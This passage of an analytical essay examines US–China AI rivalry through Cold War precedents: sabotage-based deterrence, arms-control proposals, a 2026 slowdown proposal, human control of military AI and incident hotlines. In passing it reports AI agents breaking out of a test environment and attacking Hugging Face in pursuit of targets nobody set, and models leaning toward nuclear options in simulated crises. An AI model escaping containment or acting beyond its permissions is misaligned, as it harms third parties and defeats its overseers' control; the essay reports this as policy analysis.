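The Iranian precedent is also weaker than it looks, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme before 1949, although it badly wanted to keep its monopoly on atomic weapons. Neither superpower attacked China's programme before China got its bomb in 1964. These cases count against the claim that great powers naturally sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. But they don't show that governments would tolerate a rival's superintelligence, which might be a far greater threat than a rival's first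 bomb.

Four of the seven conditions still apply after the reply: a recognisable line, visibility, an attack that works and a shared understanding. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists similar requirements for any regime built on threats of sabotage: clear red lines that each side can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the threat.

### Seeing the threshold in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals would often misjudge each other's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Washington might then attack a harmless project. Analysts might also watch chips and data centres closely but miss an improved algorithm that matters more. Arnold's example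 is R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, which took far less money and hardware than comparable American models and surprised senior officials in Washington.

Each side would also know that the other might be about to act on bad information. A government that expects sabotage has a reason to sabotage first, and its rival can work this out too. Arnold adds that spying could make things worse, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably also steal the research.

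The Modern War Institute essay compares this with the first Soviet nuclear test. In the weeks after the test, British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the explosion. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the US nuclear monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. A new AI system leaves no such trace, and its own developers might take some time to agree on what they had built.

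Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put superintelligence months or years after the start of a recursion, which would give rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid to test that threshold. Finally, they argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

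The power-grid example supports their argument less than they suppose. A vague red line can work for a power grid because everyone would notice a blackout. But recursive self-improvement might look much the same from outside as the AI-assisted research before it, with the same buildings and chips. A year-long process would give a rival plenty of time to respond, but only if the rival knew it had begun.

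Their last reply is better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race, also finds that the risk of escalation rises both under deterrence and in an open race. But under MAIM, a government that misreads the evidence has a ready-made reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments would attack anyway, and that agreed steps and regular talks would at least make the attacks less chaotic. That answer depends on their prediction about how states behave, which the early nuclear record does little to support.

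### Whether sabotage deters or only delays

A country that loses a data centre can build another or move the training elsewhere. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raise a deeper problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up to avoid sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged, so it might as well try. MAD was different because an attacker would have lost cities that it could have kept by not attacking.

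Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might press on. They think threats would still be useful because the rival would have to divert money from research to protection. The threats might also steer the rival towards less dangerous methods, if other states made clear that their target would be autonomous AI research. And if the rival ignored every warning, its intentions would be easier to judge. They don't expect MAIM to last as long as MAD, and hope only that it would hold for some years, until governments could move to agreements that each could verify.

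Delay could be valuable on those terms, particularly if companies used the time to make their systems safer. But *Against racing to AGI* suggests that several years of stable deterrence might raise the chance that advanced AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, since each side would want systems that strongly favour it and police its rivals.

### Whether the threat would start a war

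An attack on a data centre in another nuclear power's territory could provoke a military response. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If Washington expected them to think this way, it would not take China's threat of sabotage seriously. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that sabotage between states has usually happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would go far beyond anything in current US-China relations.

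Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is close to an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence. They expect others to come to accept this view, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930. Opinion may well change, but a threat deters only if the rival already believes it. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that MAIM as a whole can work only once the important governments and companies share its assumptions.

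How much of this matters depends on whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it, in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House. He argues that to disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at once, using a plan that it could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and keep vital systems off computer networks. The Modern War Institute essay is slightly more tentative, arguing that AI might make submarines easier to find but would also help to hide them.

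If Fearon is right, a rival's superintelligence is less of a threat to a nuclear power's survival, so there is less reason to sabotage it. Sabotage would also remain dangerous, because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If he is wrong, the case for sabotage is much stronger. But governments may not know whether he is right. Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could start a war.

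Some of the critics would borrow a different part of the Cold War experience. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack to prevent it, just as a country with missile submarines had less reason to fire early.

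This makes Frelinger and Mueller's plan closer to the stabilising part of MAD than MAIM is. But the plan conflicts directly with MAIM, because a data centre that is hard to disrupt is also hard to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues might see protecting it as a bid for dominance.

### An illustration with numbers

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why beliefs about risk matter so much. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0 to each side. A side that races alone gains V if all goes well, but has a probability p of a catastrophe in which it loses L instead. Its expected gain is (1 − p)V − pL, which is above zero when p is less than V/(V + L). If L is nine times V, racing alone is better for that side than mutual restraint when p is below 10 percent.

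Let V be 10 and L be 90. If Washington thinks p is 5 percent and Beijing thinks it is 20 percent, racing looks worth 5 to Washington and −10 to Beijing. Washington therefore races and Beijing doesn't, even though they want the same things and fear the same disaster equally.

Beijing's caution may not last, either. Once it expects Washington to race, holding back is no longer worth 0, because China may end up under American dominance. A catastrophe caused by an American system could also harm China as much as one caused by its own. If joining the race added little to the danger, Beijing would face roughly the same p either way and have little reason to stay out. Restraint therefore requires each side to think p is high and believe the other does too.

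The example also shows how strong the RAND objection is. Suppose sabotage would stop the American project before it produced either the prize or the disaster, and Washington would lose only the money it had spent, say 1. Racing would still be the better choice unless sabotage succeeded more than five times in six.

The risk of a nuclear attack on an equal was much easier to calculate. Once both sides had secure retaliatory forces, an attack was almost certain to bring disaster. An optimist might have put the chance at 60 percent and a pessimist at 99, but both figures are far above the 10 percent threshold and lead to the same decision. American and Soviet planners could agree on this despite their many other disagreements, because both could see enough of the weapons that would survive. With AI, informed people disagree about whether the risk exceeds that threshold. Garton Ash (2026), in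 *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reports that Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, puts the chance that killer robots murder everyone at 10 to 20 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, puts the chance of human extinction at 50 percent, and explains that he chose the number because he has no idea how to estimate the real one.

The threshold also falls as the loss grows. If L were 99 times V, the threshold would be 1 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In this example, that limit implies a loss more than 300,000 times the gain. They contrast his caution with AI leaders who tolerate risks of 10 percent or more. Those leaders may want the prize more than Compton did, or they may think that someone else will race if they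 stop.

Sarah Kreps thinks faster progress might help the two sides agree about p. In her contribution to the RAND collection, she argues that the most dangerous period is a long and ambiguous approach to AGI, when states know little about each other's abilities. A faster and more open race could give them common expectations. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, replies in effect that haste raises p, because companies and governments under pressure neglect safety. Both could be right, but in Kreps's proposal openness rather than speed would bring the two sides' beliefs together, and a slower race could be just as open.

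### Would a stronger China make the rivalry safer?

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that if China got somewhat more powerful AI, it "might be even a stabilizing thing". He was speaking in the council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, an interview recorded on 24 June 2026. He reasoned that the only country to use atomic bombs did so when no other country had them, and that once others acquired the bomb, using it became too dangerous. He was arguing against making the American lead the main aim of policy, because he worries more about criminals and terrorists getting dangerous models.

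The nuclear record supports him only in part. The United States kept its monopoly for four years after it bombed Nagasaki but made no further atomic attacks, so something besides fear of retaliation must also have restrained it. Parity also took a long time to become stable, and the Cuban missile crisis came thirteen years after the first Soviet test.

Mallaby's case is strongest if, as he believes, AI power grows gradually and depends on how widely a country uses it. He calls the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins outright the "singularity delusion". If he is right, a slightly stronger China would be harder to coerce, and neither side would gain much by rushing. But if recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into dominance, a close race would be the most frightening kind, because either side might win it. As a commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article noted,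 rivals have less incentive for sabotage if they are confident that the gap will stay small throughout. China's progress today cannot make them confident that the gap would stay small during recursive self-improvement.

### The missing Hiroshima

The bombings of August 1945 showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* describes how quickly people saw the implications. Within days of the first bomb, the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, called for an international body with real power over the weapon. *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller in 1946.

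No agreement followed. Hiroshima showed everyone the size of L in the example above, but governments could not learn from it how likely they were to suffer the same fate. In 1946, no other country could yet carry out such an attack on the United States. Soviet weapons later raised p, and the serious limits came after that.

AI has had no comparable event, and Timothy Garton Ash, a historian and columnist for The Guardian, doubts that one would be enough. He mentions that OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He is almost certain that some AI disaster is coming, but he sees "no obvious logic" of mutual assured destruction between Washington and Beijing, and he expects the first disaster to hurt some countries and companies much more than others. About ten companies are also competing to build the technology,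 whereas each nuclear power had one state programme. Even for nuclear weapons, he adds, the NPT did not enter into force until a quarter of a century after Hiroshima.

His point about unequal harm needs a qualification. The first atomic bombs fell on only one country, but people everywhere drew the lesson because any city could be next. An AI disaster could have the same effect if other governments believed their own systems might fail the same way, but it would have much less effect if they could blame one careless company. A system that escaped its developers' control despite good precautions would probably alarm Beijing more than a criminal cyberattack on American hospitals.

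There may also be no single disaster to learn from. *Today's AI Threat*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, compares AI with nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. The article's examples of AI harm are disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken people's shared sense of what is true. These harms spread through society in ways that are hard to trace. The Modern War Institute essay similarly notes that widely useful technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, so even a very powerful AI might not change the world immediately.

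Slow harm gives governments more time to respond, and it gives rivals less reason to bomb each other's data centres. But it also makes it harder to agree on how great the danger is, since each year's damage is small and has several possible causes. For example, scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the early 1980s, almost forty years after Hiroshima, and they still disagree about how severe it would be.

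## Agreed limits between Washington and Beijing

Two governments can agree to a limit without agreeing on how great the danger is, because each only has to prefer the limit to no limit. In the narrow sense, arms control means a negotiated ceiling, like SALT I, or a negotiated ban, like the Limited Test Ban Treaty, that applies to countries that already have the weapon. Writers who want something similar for AI disagree about what it would cover.

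Washington and Beijing could agree to limit military uses of AI and leave companies free to train any model they like. Or they could limit particular capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software or helping to design a virus. They would then have to stop anyone from building or releasing a model with those capabilities. Some writers would instead limit the pace of development, so that companies took longer over each new model. Limits on capability or pace cost an economy much more than a ban on a military use, because the models they hold back are also commercial products.

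The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, notes that China could stay out of the American-Soviet nuclear limits because its forces were too small to interfere with them. In AI, however, China is one of the two main parties.

### Ferguson's case for détente

The historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, thinks the two countries urgently need limits. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, he calls for a new détente, or relaxation of tension, based on AI arms control. The next day he published a version for general readers in The Free Press, *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026).

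Ferguson begins with the fear of a cyberattack. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to 18 months. Ferguson concludes that for at least six months the United States would have a powerful weapon that China lacked, and compares this advantage with the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

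Xi Jinping might reasonably fear that Washington would use its lead before China caught up, which gives him a reason to act first. Ferguson thinks the obvious target would be Taiwan, which makes nearly all the world's most advanced chips. China might not have to invade. In a scenario Ferguson borrows from the scholar Eyck Freymann, Beijing claims the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenges the United States to resist.

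During the Cold War, the Soviet Union put off talks on limits until it had caught up with the United States, but he argues that China should want them now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. He thinks the United States should want them too, because it cannot afford an uncontrolled race. It has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024, and its war with Iran used up munitions that will take many months to replace.

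The warning about Taiwan is the strongest part of Ferguson's argument, because it holds even if Mythos is not a decisive weapon, as long as Xi fears it might be. The reversal is harder to accept. Between 1945 and 1949 the Soviet Union was also behind and exposed to attack, yet it rejected the Baruch Plan and built its own bomb. Ferguson explains the difference by arguing that Truman's government showed more self-restraint than Trump's. He may be right, but a government that doubts its rival's restraint has just as much reason to doubt that its rival will keep an agreement. China's reluctance to discuss nuclear limits before it catches up also fits the Soviet pattern.

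Ferguson is also vague about what the two countries would give up. He wants them to use their joint lead to keep "Mythos-level models" from spreading, which is nonproliferation, and he wants a binding agreement among companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Neither measure would restrict what Washington or Beijing built for its own use. If Xi fears an American cyberattack, an agreement that let the United States keep Mythos would do little to reassure him.

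### Weapons to count or an industry to win

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject the idea of agreed limits between Washington and Beijing altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the Virginia think tank that published the paper in July, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

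Dodge and Hochberg argue that counting weapons and capping their number makes no sense for AI, because it is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. In their view, countries are really competing over chips, chip factories, engineers and electricity, and the United States should deny China as much of this as possible while developing its own AI as fast as it can.

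The paper discloses that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote this part, which doesn't make the argument wrong. However, the paper claims that the AI plans Washington and Beijing published in July 2025 both made the mistake of treating AI as something to count and cap. That claim is weak, because neither plan sounds much like SALT in the paper's own description. The American government was trying to win an economic and technological race, and the Chinese plan was about international cooperation and technology sharing.

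The point about inventories is a much stronger argument against capping the number of models than against banning a particular use. Chemistry is also a huge civilian industry, yet most governments have agreed not to make or use chemical weapons without having to cap the output of chemical plants.

Dodge and Hochberg's other main argument is that China favours AI arms control because it would gain from it. They think China is behind, so it benefits if everyone else slows down. They also think it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will enforce a treaty against American companies while the Communist Party ignores it at home. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme supports their point about the Soviet record. The INF Treaty fits their case less well, because American inspectors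 watched the Soviet Union destroy its missiles, although decades later Washington accused Russia of breaking the treaty.

The argument works only if the country that is behind also cheats. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead, with progress measured in months of work at the current pace. If the Americans work at half speed for a year while the Chinese carry on as before, the Americans make six months' progress and the Chinese make twelve, so the gap shrinks to two months. If both sides work at half speed, the gap in ability stays the same, and the Chinese need sixteen months instead of eight to reach the point where the Americans started. An honest mutual slowdown therefore doesn't help the country that is behind catch up, and it prolongs the period in which that country is vulnerable.

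Ferguson disagrees with Dodge and Hochberg about whether the United States should accept limits, but they agree that China, being behind, has a strong reason to want them. Whether that is true depends on the kind of limit. A country that is behind would gain from a limit that stopped its rival at a fixed level of ability and let it catch up. It would gain much less from a rule that slowed both countries equally.

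The embargo that Dodge and Hochberg prefer also has difficulties. They cite estimates that American and allied control over the key inputs could last five to ten years, and they want much stricter enforcement. But they report that Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers containing restricted chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought access to such chips through cloud services. They say that computing power is not amenable to inspections or ceilings, yet their embargo requires someone to track where the chips go. An embargo is still easier to monitor than a treaty, which would require a view inside Chinese data centres, because a few companies outside China make most of the equipment and officials can watch them.

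### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked for a limit on the pace of AI development. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not ask companies to stop training models.

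Amodei includes China only in the last and loosest of his three steps. Companies would first accept evaluators, and companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards. Finally, democratic governments would "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments" as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

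According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei attached a condition to the proposal, arguing that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, along with measures against stealing models or training new ones on their output without permission. To Chinese officials, this would look like the mutual slowdown in the example above with an embargo added. China would stay behind for longer and have fewer chips for catching up.

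Beijing's reaction was hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Alberto also reports, second-hand, that Xi himself called it a "Cold War playbook". The reaction is evidence against the view that China will accept almost any slowdown because it is behind. Neither Amodei nor Washington had offered to ease the chip restrictions, so the reaction is much weaker evidence of how China would respond to such an offer.

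In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci objected to Amodei calling China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He cited research which found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. He suggested talking about what both sides stand to lose, as in SALT. Tone probably matters less than the terms on offer. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and signed the INF Treaty with it four years later.

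China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubts its ability to control frontier models, it may concentrate on putting good-enough AI into hardware in settings from barracks to factories, and try to stop the United States from turning better models into practical advantages. A limit on the pace of frontier development would then offer China little beyond slowing the United States.

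The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, was more hopeful about talks, though it did not expect a treaty. It wanted American and Chinese officials to use a dialogue planned for September to share their concerns about losing control of AI and start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. Those concerns are a sensible reason to discuss speed, but they don't address the Chinese complaint about being kept behind.

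In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) made fun of the sudden agreement among AI executives and called the decision to slow down "nonrational", although he had spent June arguing that both the companies and the superpowers should slow down. He reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI of wanting permission to form a cartel. But Ferguson took the evidence of what recent models had done very seriously, and thought it was the real reason Anthropic had changed its mind.

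The essay's survey of chatbots deserves less weight as evidence. Ferguson asked five chatbots for the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, and summarized their answers as ranging from below 10 percent to above 50. Four gave their own estimates, all 10 percent or less. The higher number came from Gemini, which declined to give an estimate and was describing researchers' views. A chatbot's answer to this question also mostly reflects what people have written about it.

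The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) also took the suspicion of a cartel seriously, but still backed a slowdown. The column pointed out that governments regulate banking, medicines and nuclear energy, whose companies also have their own interests. It named competition between companies and between states as the two biggest obstacles.

Trump had made his view of the second obstacle clear before Amodei wrote. In May he postponed an order to set up voluntary government reviews of new models. Ferguson quotes him explaining that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version in June. Alberto reports that in September Trump turned down the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

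Trump sounded more accommodating in November, though not consistently. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Back at the White House he announced "joint guardrails" with China and repeated that whoever wins will win. The remarks are consistent if he is willing to accept only limits that do not reduce the American lead. That condition would rule out most limits on pace, and probably most limits on capability.

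### Human control over weapons

American and Chinese leaders have voiced limits only on the military use of AI. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans rather than AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites this agreement as a precedent for cooperation on shared dangers and notes that nobody meant it to end the rivalry.

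The statement that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons is a real precedent, but neither government gave up much by agreeing to it, since neither had any obvious wish to let software launch its missiles. The statement also covers only the decision itself, so it would still be satisfied if an officer ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles.

Trump and Xi apparently went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement on CNBC the next day, using "SI", for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". According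 to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The White House had published the 2024 commitment in its account of the Lima meeting.

Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. If humans must take part in any military decision, a ship's defences may not fire at an incoming missile on their own, even when a sailor would react too slowly. If the rule covers only major actions, the ship's defences would probably be allowed to do so, and perhaps a drone could pick its own targets in a small skirmish. Neither leader has said what counts as a major action.

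"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". Later in the interview, Bessent said that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved". A general who orders an offensive satisfies that rule even if software then chooses every target. On that reading, the agreement would forbid almost nothing that armies now do. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work in practice, including how either would know if the other broke it.

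Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that governments need clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans. Without them, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He added that China's army wants AI partly so that its commanders can decide faster than their enemies. That aim gives it a reason to keep human review as brief as possible.

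The United States has similar ambitions. Frudd reports that in September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to protect human judgment and accountability in the armed forces, but neither has passed. Such a law could give American officers a definition that the leaders' agreement lacks, though it would not bind China.

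The Shenzhen agreement shows that the two governments can keep a military subject apart from their commercial quarrel. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He was probably right, which may be why Trump could accept the agreement. But it is therefore little evidence of whether the two governments could agree on a limit that did affect competition.

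China Books Review proposes extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse. Two governments can promise to keep nuclear launches in human hands because a launch is a government's decision. The principle fits poorly when a terrorist uses a model to design a virus, because a human already controls that decision. Preventing such an attack requires limiting the model's capabilities or access to them.

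### Whether negotiators could keep up

Kissinger and Allison worried that AI would change too quickly for long negotiations. SALT I took about 30 months to negotiate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), put the doubling time at roughly four months. At these rates, the length would double roughly five to ten times in 30 months.

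| Doubling time | Doublings in 30 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 4.7 | about 25-fold |
| 4 months | 7.5 | about 180-fold |
| 89 days | 10.3 | about 1,200-fold |

If models could do 16-hour tasks when the talks opened, then at the slowest of these rates they could do tasks of about ten working weeks by the signing. If task length doubled every four months, they could do tasks that take a person well over a year. A ceiling that negotiators set in the first month, at the level of the best models then available, would be far out of date by the signing.

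METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks, and the best models had already reached that level. Nobody can therefore say with confidence which row describes the present, or whether any of them will hold for another 30 months. Task length is also not a measure of danger, so a model that can work for a year on accounting software is not 180 times more dangerous than one that can work for two days.

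Technical change also weakened nuclear limits, though less severely than it might weaken limits on AI. During the SALT talks, the United States began to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. SALT I limited missile launchers, not warheads, so both sides could add thousands of warheads without violating it. The number of launchers mattered less each year as a result. A limit on the computing power used in training could also matter less over time if developers learned to get better models from the same chips.

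American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963. But they had been discussing a wider test ban on and off since 1958, and they finished quickly only after they dropped the ban on underground explosions, which was the hardest part to check.

A limit on pace avoids some of this difficulty if it is a procedure. Amodei's evaluators would confirm that a company had taken adequate time to make a model safe, whatever the model could do, so negotiators would not have to predict what models could do in two years. Negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as adequate time, and the evaluators would have to improve their tests as fast as companies improved their models.

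Limits on use should stay relevant longer than limits on capability. The rule that a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons means the same thing whether the model advising that person can work for an hour or a year. But the human's role in the decision may shrink as the advice gets better, because an officer who has seen a system be right many times will find it hard to overrule. A limit on use also applies only when someone is using the system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing targets that nobody had given them, and a promise about how governments will use AI doesn't cover that.

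## Hotlines and incident channels

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open an incident channel to warn each other when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, does something its developers did not intend. A government may want to explain such an incident before its rival assumes the worst. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

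### The Washington–Moscow link

The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in August 1963, was a teletype circuit rather than a telephone. It ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government wrote in its own language and the other translated. Text was slower than speech, but it left a record and gave a leader time to consult his advisers before answering. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour, so they would have noticed a failure quickly. The agreement that set up the link reserved it for emergencies but did not list which events qualified.

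The first serious use of the hotline came in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson on the first morning, and the two governments exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. Soviet observers might have taken the flights for American entry into the war, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt.

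The Liberty message is the closest Cold War precedent for an AI incident channel, because it explained a sudden event that the other side could see but might misread. Johnson could send it quickly because the aircraft were American and he knew where they were going.

The hotline also carried threats. Two days later Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to Syria. Washington used the line again during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, but American forces still went on worldwide alert after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev threatened to send troops to the region. The two governments understood each other well enough that night, but they disagreed about what should happen in Egypt, and a faster connection could not settle that disagreement.

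### From a single line to regular notices

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems and to give notice of missile tests aimed in the other's direction.

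The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more common danger. American and Soviet warships had followed each other closely for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the Walker, collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The agreement required captains to keep their distance and barred them from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy could build.

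The Chernobyl disaster led to a similar rule for civilian accidents. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. By the end of September, governments had negotiated a convention requiring a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that might affect them. The convention is in some ways a better model for AI than the hotline, since it covers accidents at civilian plants and doesn't assume that the governments are close to war.

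In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. The centres handled routine notices, so officials did not need to involve a president each time one side tested a missile. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Barack Obama used this channel on 31 October 2016 to warn Putin about Russian interference in the American election, months after the emails that Russian hackers had stolen from the Democratic Party became public.

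In his message about the Liberty, Johnson was correcting a possible mistake, which Kosygin had every reason to want corrected. Obama's warning was an objection to something Russia had done on purpose. A line can carry both kinds of message, but it reduces danger much more reliably when the danger comes from a mistake.

### What a confidence-building measure leaves out

Erica Lonergan, a scholar of international security, tells much of this history in War on the Rocks (2026) and uses it to classify the September agreement. She counts the planned dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

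She thinks arms control for AI is unlikely for now, partly for the familiar reasons that cheating would be hard to detect and governments would be reluctant to disclose what their systems can do. Governments also don't know how much military advantage AI will bring, so they don't know what they would be giving up.

A warning line requires some disclosure, even though it requires no limits. A useful warning about an AI agent that has broken into a power company would explain how the agent got in, which would reveal something to the recipient about the agent's abilities and the weakness it used. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

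Lonergan also sees risks of misunderstanding inside the armed forces. She describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. She also cites research in which some language models, including one from DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. These dangers resemble the ones the hotline addressed, since both governments would want to correct a false report before anyone acted on it.

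She acknowledges that governments can easily drop voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Negotiators can also come to value the talks for their own sake and forget what they were meant to achieve. But even a broken promise can be a useful warning. If a government that has always announced its exercises suddenly stops, its neighbours have a reason to look more closely.

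### Talks between Washington and Beijing since 2023

Official talks on AI began with the meeting between Biden and Xi near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

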